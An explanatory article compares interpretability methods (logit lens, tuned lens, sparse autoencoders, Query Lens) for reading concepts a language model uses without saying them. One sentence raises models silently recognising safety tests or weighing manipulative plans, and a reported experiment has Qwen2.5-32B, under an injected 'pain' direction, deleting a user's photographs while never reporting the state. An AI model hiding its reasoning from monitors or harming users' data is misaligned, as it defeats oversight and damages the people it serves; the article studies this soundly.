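# Reading concepts a language model activates without outputting them: the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens compared

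## What does it mean for a language model to hold a concept it does not say?

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The obvious way to answer is to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has, so some part of the computation should represent "spider". A concept that the model needs to reach its answer but never writes is called an intermediate. The example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

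Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, includes finding intermediate concepts in a model's internal numbers. Researchers have three main tools for this: the logit lens, which dates from 2020; sparse autoencoders, which they began applying to language models in 2023; and the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Their interest is partly practical, because a model might recognise that it is in a safety test, or weigh a manipulative plan, without writing anything about it.

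In the spider example, a model trained on enough text about webs and eight-legged creatures could link the two directly, without representing the spider, and give the same answer. To tell which route the model took, we have to look inside it, which requires knowing a little about its structure.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, mostly words and pieces of words. It then turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version uses 1,600 numbers per token (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). OLMo 3 32B, a more recent model with public weights, has 64 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token.

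Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes on the sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP term comes from a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is an activation. In the spider prompt, the model has to produce the answer at the last token, "is", but the clue about webs is a few tokens earlier, so attention has to carry information forward.

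At the top of the stack the model turns the final vector into a prediction. It multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is the inner product of its row with the final vector. Softmax then converts scores $s_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 3 and 1, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Softmax keeps the tokens in the same order, so the scores alone are enough to rank them.

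A normalisation step rescales the vector before the unembedding. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that simplified accounts can leave this step out because, for a given input, most of the operation folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving only a single scaling factor. That factor multiplies every score equally, so it makes the probabilities more or less peaked but doesn't change the top token.

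The model applies the unembedding only to the final vector, so a middle-layer activation doesn't have to make sense as words. A method that reads a middle layer therefore needs some account of how that layer represents concepts.

### Concepts as directions

The usual account is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that the activation extends further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present. The classic illustration, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) repeat in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is arithmetic on word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is roughly the vector for "queen". In general, if concepts 1, 2 and so on have directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is

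$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

The way a layer computes gives us reason to expect concepts to be stored as directions. Each part of a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, and a weighted sum is an inner product with some direction. A unit in the next layer can therefore pick out a concept stored as a direction in one step, while a concept stored in a more complicated form would take several.

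The evidence supports a moderate version of the idea. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation often changes behaviour in the expected way. But Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, such as representations that require nonlinear decoding, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

Even where it does hold, we still have to find out which directions represent which concepts. No axis in the residual stream is special, because we could rotate every vector, undo the rotation in the weights, and have the same model. So the 712th number of an activation need not mean anything by itself. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens differ mainly in how they choose directions.

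### More concepts than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to need many more concepts than that. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that more than fifty thousand tokens have to fit into a few thousand dimensions at most, even before counting abstract concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use directions that are only almost perpendicular, and high-dimensional spaces contain vast numbers of these. The slight overlap between directions causes interference, so when one concept is active, a concept whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

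Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained to compress artificial concepts into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When most concepts were active at once, the networks kept the few most important ones and dropped the rest. When each concept was rarely active, the networks kept extra ones, which they at first stored in opposed pairs, with one concept as the exact negative of another. For example, suppose a single dimension stores concept A as $+1$ and concept B as $-1$. If only A is active, the reading for A is $1$ and the reading for B is $-1$, which the network clips to zero, so both readings are correct. If A and B are active together, they cancel and the network loses both, but this seldom happens when the concepts are rare.

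*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many concepts a model can store in $d$ dimensions. Suppose there are $m$ concepts with strengths between $-1$ and $1$, at most $k$ of them are active at once, and a single inner product has to recover each strength with an error below $\epsilon$. If the inner product of any two different concepts' directions is smaller than $\epsilon/k$ in absolute value, the $k$ active concepts together add an error of less than $\epsilon$ to each reading. Suitably chosen random directions meet this condition once $d$ is of the order of $k^2 \log m$, so the number of storable concepts can grow exponentially with $d$. Doubling $k$, however, roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that no other choice of directions can do much better.

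The same paper distinguishes the direction that writes a concept into an activation from the direction that reads it out. Suppose a model writes "cat" as $(1, 0)$ and "happy" as $(1, 1)$. These directions overlap heavily, but an inner product with $(1, -1)$ recovers "cat" perfectly and ignores "happy", while $(0, 1)$ does the reverse. So a direction that reads a concept well is not necessarily the right one to add to insert that concept.

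The mathematics of superposition is more settled than whether large language models use it. Researchers have extracted millions of interpretable directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats this as direct evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues caution that the extraction methods can return interpretable directions even without superposition. Their caution seems fair, especially since the experimenter fixes the number of directions in advance.

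### Present, used, reportable

"The model holds the concept of a spider" can mean that an activation contains information about spiders, that the model uses that information, or that the model could report it. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

To tell whether a concept is present in an activation, we need a readout, which is any procedure that takes an activation and returns concepts. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. If any readout is allowed, though, presence is almost trivial. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input to a deterministic model determines its hidden states, so strictly they hold no new information. A powerful enough probe could solve the spider riddle by itself. Saying that a concept is present is therefore informative only if the readout is too simple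 to work out the concept on its own.

Even a simple readout can succeed without detecting anything the model has learned. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B process nine numbered sentences while they added a vector to the activations of one, then trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence. On a copy of the network with random, untrained weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% in a control with shuffled labels. It could do this because the architecture passes along a trace of the added vector even without training.

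To show that a model uses a concept, one has to change the concept inside the activation, let the computation continue, and see whether the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far a concept's use can differ from its presence. They took a probe that reads truth and falsehood from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. Only 22 features were among both the 200 that the probe weighted most and the 200 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe used flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they picked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the shared features still flipped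 more answers than the probe-only ones, but the gap was smaller (12% against 8.5%), so the exact ratio is not reliable.

For the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changes the answer to 6, which rules out a shortcut that bypasses the concept. If removing a concept had changed nothing, the result would have been less informative, because the model may have a second copy of the concept elsewhere or another route to the same answer.

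Testing whether a model can report a concept requires asking it. If asked which animal it had in mind, Claude will presumably say a spider, but it can reread the prompt and solve the riddle again, so the answer reveals little about the earlier computation. Experimenters get around this by injecting a concept that the text doesn't contain. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a genuine self-report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and not to be inferred from the model's earlier output. The strictest requirement is that the report come from a representation of the state itself, so simply turning the state into words is not enough. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that existing experiments fall short of this, because models may detect only that something is unusual.

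In one experiment, a concept was present in a model and affected its behaviour, but the model did not report it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a "pain" direction, which separates descriptions of pain from those of sadness, fear and similar states, into three models with public weights. A linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy just before the model reported, so the information was present. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when the injected direction was for sadness. Yet when Ferrara asked what had changed, that model named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

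After a small amount of extra training, the models named the injected state correctly, so their earlier failure to report it does not show that they were unable to. Results also depend heavily on test conditions. When Rubin and colleagues altered a sentence at the first layer, the fully trained OLMo model identified it 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% of the time when they made the same alteration at layer 6. Early in training, the model answered at chance, although the probe was already right 98.3% of the time. Whether a concept is reportable therefore always depends on the model, the question and the place in the network. Gurnee and colleagues use a deliberately loose definition, calling a concept verbalizable if the model could put it into words if the occasion arose, whether or not it ever does.

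### A toy activation

A made-up example small enough to work by hand is useful for comparing the methods. Take a model with two dimensions and two words in its vocabulary. The rows of its unembedding are

$$\text{spider} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{eight} = (0, 1)$$

so at the final layer the first coordinate is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "eight". There is no normalisation. Partway through the spider prompt, at some middle layer, the activation is

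$$h = (0.1,\ 0.9)$$

This middle layer happens to store "spider" on the second coordinate, and the later layers process that coordinate accordingly, so the correct reading of $h$ is a strong "spider". Someone who knew only the unembedding would see 0.9 on the coordinate for "eight". The logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens do not all return the same word when applied to this $h$.

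nostalgebraist observed that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the unembedding would turn its middle activations into gibberish. Training discourages this. Each layer adds to what it receives, so information stays where it is unless a layer changes it, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Middle layers should therefore share some of the final layer's coordinates, but the extent has to be measured.

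In the toy example, no readout of $h$ alone can show whether the 0.9 affects the answer, because that depends on what the later layers do with it.

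## How does the logit lens read a middle layer, and when does it fail?

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ at one token position, applies the model's own final normalisation, multiplies the result by the unembedding, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every position and layer. Much of its appeal is that it requires no training and takes little more compute than running the model.

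For the toy activation $h = (0.1,\ 0.9)$, the scores are 0.1 for "spider" and 0.9 for "eight", which softmax turns into about 31% and 69%. So the logit lens returns "eight", although this layer stores "spider" on the second coordinate. The mistake would be hard to notice, because "eight" is also the correct answer to the riddle. A researcher would probably conclude that the model had already solved the riddle, when it had only identified the animal.

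The readout is wrong because the logit lens assumes that every layer uses the last layer's coordinates. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this as assuming that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output.

### Why the trick works at all

The final vector is the middle activation plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L} u_j$$

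Here $u_j$ is the update from layer $j$, and $L$ is the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens amounts to setting the sum to zero. The logit lens is therefore exact at the last layer, and at earlier layers it leaves out whatever the remaining layers add.

Those remaining updates can add new content, such as the number of legs. We want to leave such additions out, because we are asking what the model has worked out so far. But the updates can also move old content to new coordinates. Suppose the next layer of the toy model only moved "spider" to the coordinate that the unembedding maps to the word "spider". Its update would be $(0.8,\ -0.8)$, the activation would become $(0.9,\ 0.1)$, and the readout would change from 69% "eight" to 69% "spider", although the model had worked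 out nothing new. The logit lens can't distinguish added content from moved content.

GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, seems to show fairly little of this relocation. *interpreting GPT* describes readouts that converge gradually on the final prediction over 48 layers. The earliest are sometimes nonsense. The next are shallow guesses, often of the right part of speech, and later guesses are better. The final top guess usually ranked high already by the middle of the network. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model's early guess for the continuation was "oreceptor", which only later became "oregressive".

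After a single layer, however, the readout looked more like the final output than like the input token. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual change. When a passage used the word "plasma" and then repeated the phrase leading up to it, GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, even though the word ranked low in the readout until the last few layers. The model had evidently kept the word in a form that the logit lens could not decode. nostalgebraist warned from the start that the method shows only part of what is in an activation.

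These readouts were also guesses about the next token, so they gave little reason to think that the logit lens would reveal intermediates. Evidence that it could came later, after researchers had learned how unevenly the method works.

### Where the coordinates drift

The logit lens works much less well on several other models than on GPT-2. nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, an open model family of similar design, and tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer before the unembedding. This helped only partly. With it, Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on one passage. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token rather than a prediction of the next one.

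Logit-lens readouts can look sensible and still be biased towards some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the readout at each layer over many texts and comparing it with the model's average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two, which would be zero if they were identical, was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models that differ in size by a factor of about 75 were 0.0068 bits apart. A word near the top of a readout may therefore be there because the method ranks it high everywhere. Checking the same layer on unrelated text before interpreting the word can reveal this.

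The underlying problem is that coordinates change with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B by the covariance of their activations, which describes how much each direction varies and which directions vary together. Two dimensions with enormous variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those removed, the covariance changed gradually from layer to layer, and layers farther apart matched less. In many models it also changed sharply just before the output. The gradual change would explain why the logit lens tends to be usable in late layers and poor in early ones.

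Many models use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. This design, called weight tying, seems to make early layers harder to read. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared three pairs of models and found that early activations are harder to align with the output in the tied models. GPT-Neo-2.7B is one of the tied models. But GPT-2 also uses weight tying, so tying can't fully explain why the logit lens works on GPT-2 and fails on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

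Recent models show the same dependence on depth. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a two-step prompt with the hidden intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". They report that the logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, on a scale that renumbers the model's layers from 0 to 100. Many researchers avoid the early layers. For example, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers.

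### The tuned lens, and why it skips ahead

If the coordinates drift, an obvious remedy is to learn a translation for each layer. Belrose and colleagues did this in 2023 with the tuned lens:

$$\text{tuned}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and rescale the activation, and the vector $b_\ell$ shifts it by a fixed amount. The model itself stays frozen. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity, which is just the logit lens, and then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction, on average over ordinary text:

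$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{tuned}(h_\ell)\right)\right]$$

The tuned lens consistently predicted the output from middle layers better than the logit lens did. It was also much less biased towards particular words and worked on models where the logit lens had failed. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports results for a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. At the first layer, the top token was correct 3.0% of the time under the logit lens and 9.0% under the tuned lens. These figures rose to 17.0% and 24.6% at the eighth layer, and to 39.0% for both at the last. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens had a disproportionate influence on the model's own output, so the lens's predictions don't rest on irrelevant correlations.

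But training a translation to predict the model's output can hide the intermediate, as the toy model shows. The correct translation swaps the coordinates, turning $(0.1,\ 0.9)$ into $(0.9,\ 0.1)$, and gives the right reading, 69% "spider". Suppose the model's final output is "eight" with certainty. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to "eight", which is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$ for the correct translation and $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$ without any translation. If activations like this one usually lead to "eight", training will move away from the correct translation and towards a map that puts all the probability on "eight", because any probability the readout gives to an intermediate that the model doesn't output counts as error.

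Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, anticipated this problem. They were testing whether a model passes through English on its way to a Chinese word, and they chose the cruder logit lens because training a lens to predict the Chinese word would "optimize away" the signal. Gurnee and colleagues later observed the effect directly. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but it ranked below predictions of the output.

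Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens, though only a single matrix, can produce the answer before the model has worked it out because the lens doesn't have to solve the problem. In their account, early activations already indicate what kind of token is coming, here a colour, and the lens returns the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 is no evidence that the model had worked out the answer by then. More generally, Barez and colleagues say that the tuned lens shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing.

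In the earliest layers it does even less than that. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that up to about layer 33 the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity. When they removed the bias term $b_\ell$, the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens almost disappeared. Normalisation aside, the scores are

$$W_U A_\ell h_\ell + W_U b_\ell$$

and the second term is the same for every activation. So nearly all of the early advantage comes from a fixed adjustment that ignores the input, probably something close to knowing which tokens are common. Part of the gain at the first layer of the 12-layer model could be of this kind.

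The untrained version also does better in other comparisons. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used each lens to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which adding a direction would change the output most. The logit lens found the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five task families, and the tuned lens did so for one. On analogies, the tuned lens picked layer 21 when the best was layer 24, and steering at layer 21 had only 8% of the effect of steering at layer 24. The Jacobian lens, a later correction, replaces the fitted map with one computed from how an activation affects later layers, so the map isn't fitted to match the current output.

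### English words inside Chinese text

The best-known study to use the logit lens on intermediate steps that a model doesn't output is by Wendler and colleagues. They tested Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" ("flower") for the model to translate into Chinese. They used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could read the probability of both versions directly from the logit lens.

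In the first half of the layers, the readout was close to uniform over the vocabulary, and neither the English nor the Chinese word stood out. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end, climbing steeply in the last five layers. The pattern held for all three sizes of Llama-2 and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. In that task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one.

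Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts, and that the English word scores highest there because, after so much English training, it is the closest word to the concept. This is a more modest claim than saying that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. They measured how much of each activation lies along directions that affect token scores, compared with what one would expect of a token's own vector. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this was only about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English. Most of the activation in the middle layers therefore pointed in directions that barely affect token scores.

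This also shows that the logit lens misses some of the information in an activation. Information about the context or the target language can lie in directions that don't affect token scores, and later layers can still use it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes a related case, in which adding certain directions to a model's activations reliably makes it carry out a task, but the logit lens can't turn those directions into relevant words. A restricted tuned lens, which could rescale coordinates but not rotate them, didn't help and made the readouts slightly less readable on four of six models.

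Later work supports the English-first pattern in other settings. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found this pattern for words that carry meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. It also found that steering worked better with directions computed from English text than with directions from the language in use. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and swapped the internal directions for English "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The model's Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long".

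How much English appears in the middle layers depends on the method, however. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a classifier that picks the language whose typical activations are closest. The logit lens showed the most English, while the other two favoured the languages of the task. English was also less prominent in models with more multilingual training, such as Aya-23 and especially Apertus-8B. Each method has its own bias. The tuned lens favours the output language for the reason already given, and the classifier was trained on activations sorted by input language. Still, the raw logit lens probably overstates how English the middle layers are, and results from Llama-2 may not hold for a more multilingual model.

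In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) intervened on activations, which avoids having to choose a readout. In Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, they copied the activation at the last prompt token from a successful translation into a failed one, one layer at a time. When the successful translation was into English, copying at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, with no measurable difference between copies from the same sentence and copies from a different one. Copies from the same sentence did better only from layer 17 onward. Because the copied activations came from translations into English, the switch alone doesn't establish that the model defaults to English. The evidence for a default is that the model settled other target languages only around layer 24. If English comes before the content, as this suggests, then part of what looks like an English word in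 the middle layers may be a general lean towards English.

### Intermediate entities in two-step questions

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for intermediates like the spider. One of their questions is about the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer. The answer is England, and the intermediate is association football. They applied the logit lens at the last token of such questions in LLaMA-2-7B. Averaged over their dataset, the intermediate's probability peaked in an earlier layer than the answer's.

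Li and colleagues rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows the order of the peaks but not how prominent the intermediate was. The measurement is also limited because many entities consist of several tokens, while the logit lens scores one token at a time. Li and colleagues average the probabilities of all the tokens in a name, which can dilute a high probability for one token. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority, takes the first token of each main word in the name and keeps the best rank among them, so an entity can rank high because of a fragment it shares with other words.

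To test whether the intermediate mattered, Li and colleagues edited the activation so that the intermediate's tokens dropped to the lowest score in the vocabulary, while the other scores changed as little as possible. In layers 15 to 20, this lowered the probability of the correct final answer. The edit inevitably disturbs other scores too, because all 32,000 depend on only 4,096 numbers, but doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. In a further experiment that didn't use the logit lens, they took the output of each attention step while the model answered only the second half of the question, and inserted it into the run on the full question. The correct answer gained most at layers 18 and 19, within the same range.

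They then used the logit lens to examine questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. Asked for the capital of the country where the song "Work from Home" originated, LLaMA-2-7B named Los Angeles or New York. The lens showed "United States of America" only at the last layer, too late for the model to look up the capital. Asked for the nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love", the model answered the United Kingdom or Italy, and the lens never showed "Donna Summer". The diagnosis is persuasive in the first case because the country does appear, just late. It is weaker in the second, since the model may have failed to retrieve Donna Summer or may have stored her, like the toy model's spider, in coordinates the unembedding doesn't share.

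## How does a sparse autoencoder find concepts, and how do they get their names?

The logit lens takes its directions from the unembedding, so it can describe an activation only in terms of output tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations themselves. Researchers train this small, separate network on many activations from one place in a frozen model, so that it learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If activations are sums of concept directions, with few concepts active at once, then training the SAE to use few directions should produce something close to the model's own directions, though researchers dispute whether it does.

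### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder of an SAE computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that detects one feature. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds an offset for each feature, which raises or lowers the bar for firing. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

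$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Feature $i$ contributes its own direction $d_i$, scaled by its strength $f_i(h)$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss, which in the original design is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain that the sum of strengths replaces the number of active features because a count would give no gradient for training. The directions $d_i$ must also have length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

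The substitute penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should stay active. Suppose a dictionary contains only the directions $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, the activation is the toy model's $h = (0.1,\ 0.9)$, and $\lambda = 0.2$. The strengths that minimise the loss are then 0.8 and 0. The penalty has removed the weak feature, as intended, but it has also reduced the strong one from 0.9 to 0.8. Many newer SAEs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. These SAEs usually need an extra loss term to revive features that have stopped firing.

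Now take the toy activation with three directions in the dictionary,

$$d_1 = (0, 1), \qquad d_2 = (1, 0), \qquad d_3 = (0.707,\ 0.707)$$

and let $K = 1$. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same three directions and no offsets. The inner products with $h$ are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.707, so only feature 1 fires, at 0.9. The rebuilt activation is $(0,\ 0.9)$. The squared error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the squared length of $h$ is 0.82, so the SAE leaves about 1.2% of the squared length unexplained.

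Raising $K$ to 2 would make this SAE worse. It would add feature 3 at 0.707 and rebuild $(0.5,\ 1.4)$, with a squared error of half the input's squared length. Features 1 and 3 overlap, so the sum counts the shared part twice. This is one reason a real encoder has its own weights. As with "cat" and "happy" earlier, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction used to write it.

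The SAE has correctly found the direction along which this layer stores "spider", without any assumption about the final layer's coordinates. But its output is only "feature 1, strength 0.9", so we still have to work out that feature 1 means "spider".

### From one-layer curiosities to Claude

Sparse coding is decades old, and neuroscientists used it to model the visual cortex long before anyone applied it to language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites only a few earlier attempts to learn feature dictionaries from pretrained models. The same year, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would recover a model's "true features". In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, extracting the millions of features already mentioned, and OpenAI scaled it up to GPT-4.

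Both Anthropic studies compared dictionaries of different sizes, as Leask and colleagues recount. In the 2023 study, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. In the 2024 study, a larger dictionary had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. So a larger dictionary can divide an old concept more finely or add a new one, and it was unclear where either process would stop.

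### Three ways to name a feature, and how each goes wrong

Researchers usually name a feature by running the model over a large body of text and reading the passages where the feature fires most strongly. If the toy model's feature 1 fired on passages about webs, tarantulas and eight-legged animals, a researcher would call it "spiders". Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers have another language model describe each feature from its passages. They can then score each description by how well it separates passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't.

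These descriptions are often good. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives examples such as "PHP code related to password hashing and verification using the bcrypt algorithm". But they can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in Gemma-2-9B that almost perfectly separated places in Italy from other places, with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The feature's automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the passages used to generate the label contained many Italian surnames.

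A label can also fit the text it was based on but be too broad for other text. Another feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The feature did not fire on the French phrase at all, so "the English words 'living room'" would have been a better label.

Judging a feature only by the passages that activate it most strongly makes it seem more coherent than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's passages from another's. Individual neurons, which researchers generally think respond to several unrelated things, looked about as coherent as learned features when the test used only the strongest activations. When the passages came from the whole range of activation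 strengths, the neurons did noticeably worse. A label based on the top passages can therefore fail to describe what a unit usually does.

Sometimes there is no evidence to check a feature's name against. *Follow the Features* (2026), which used SAE features to choose training data, looked up its four most important features in Neuronpedia, a public database. For three of them, the database had no record of the text they had fired on, and one of those three also had no description.

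Even an accurate description of this kind covers only what makes a feature fire. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding instead shows which tokens the feature promotes. This is the logit lens applied to a single feature, and it requires no text. Like the logit lens, it can give the feature the name of an output it promotes rather than the concept it represents. In the toy model, $W_U d_1 = (0, 1)$, so feature 1 gets the name "eight", although it means "spider". In real models the result is often a list of word fragments, especially in early layers.

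A newer option is to have a language model describe the direction in prose. *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses verbalisers, which are models trained to turn a whole activation into a description. Researchers at Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, found that a verbaliser also gives fairly coherent descriptions of single SAE directions, although it had probably never seen one in training. This result is surprising, but a fluent description of an unfamiliar input may still be wrong.

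### Query Lens: following a feature through later layers

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, repair the token-based method by including what later layers do with a feature. Adding a feature to the residual stream also changes what each later attention or MLP step adds to it. For a small change, the Jacobian $J_k$ of step $k$ describes this effect: it is the matrix that records how much each number the step adds would change per unit change in each number it reads. The scores for the tokens that feature $i$ promotes are then

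$$s = W_U \left[\prod_{k}(I + J_k)\right] d_i$$

where the product runs over all later steps, with the latest on the left. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the feature travelling unchanged along the residual stream. If we drop every $J_k$, only $W_U d_i$ remains, which is the logit lens.

Suppose the toy model has one more layer and that it swaps the two coordinates, which moves "spider" to where the unembedding expects it. The layer's update to an activation $(x, y)$ is $(y - x,\ x - y)$, so

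$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I + J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $(I + J)\,d_1 = (1, 0)$. Query Lens names the feature "spider".

The method also has an input-side version, which starts from the encoder direction and works back through the earlier layers to find which input tokens would most increase the feature's strength. For one GPT-2 feature, using the encoder direction with no correction for the layers in between gave "stuff", "grain", "issance" and "banks", while Query Lens gave "food", "grocery", "famine" and "supermarket".

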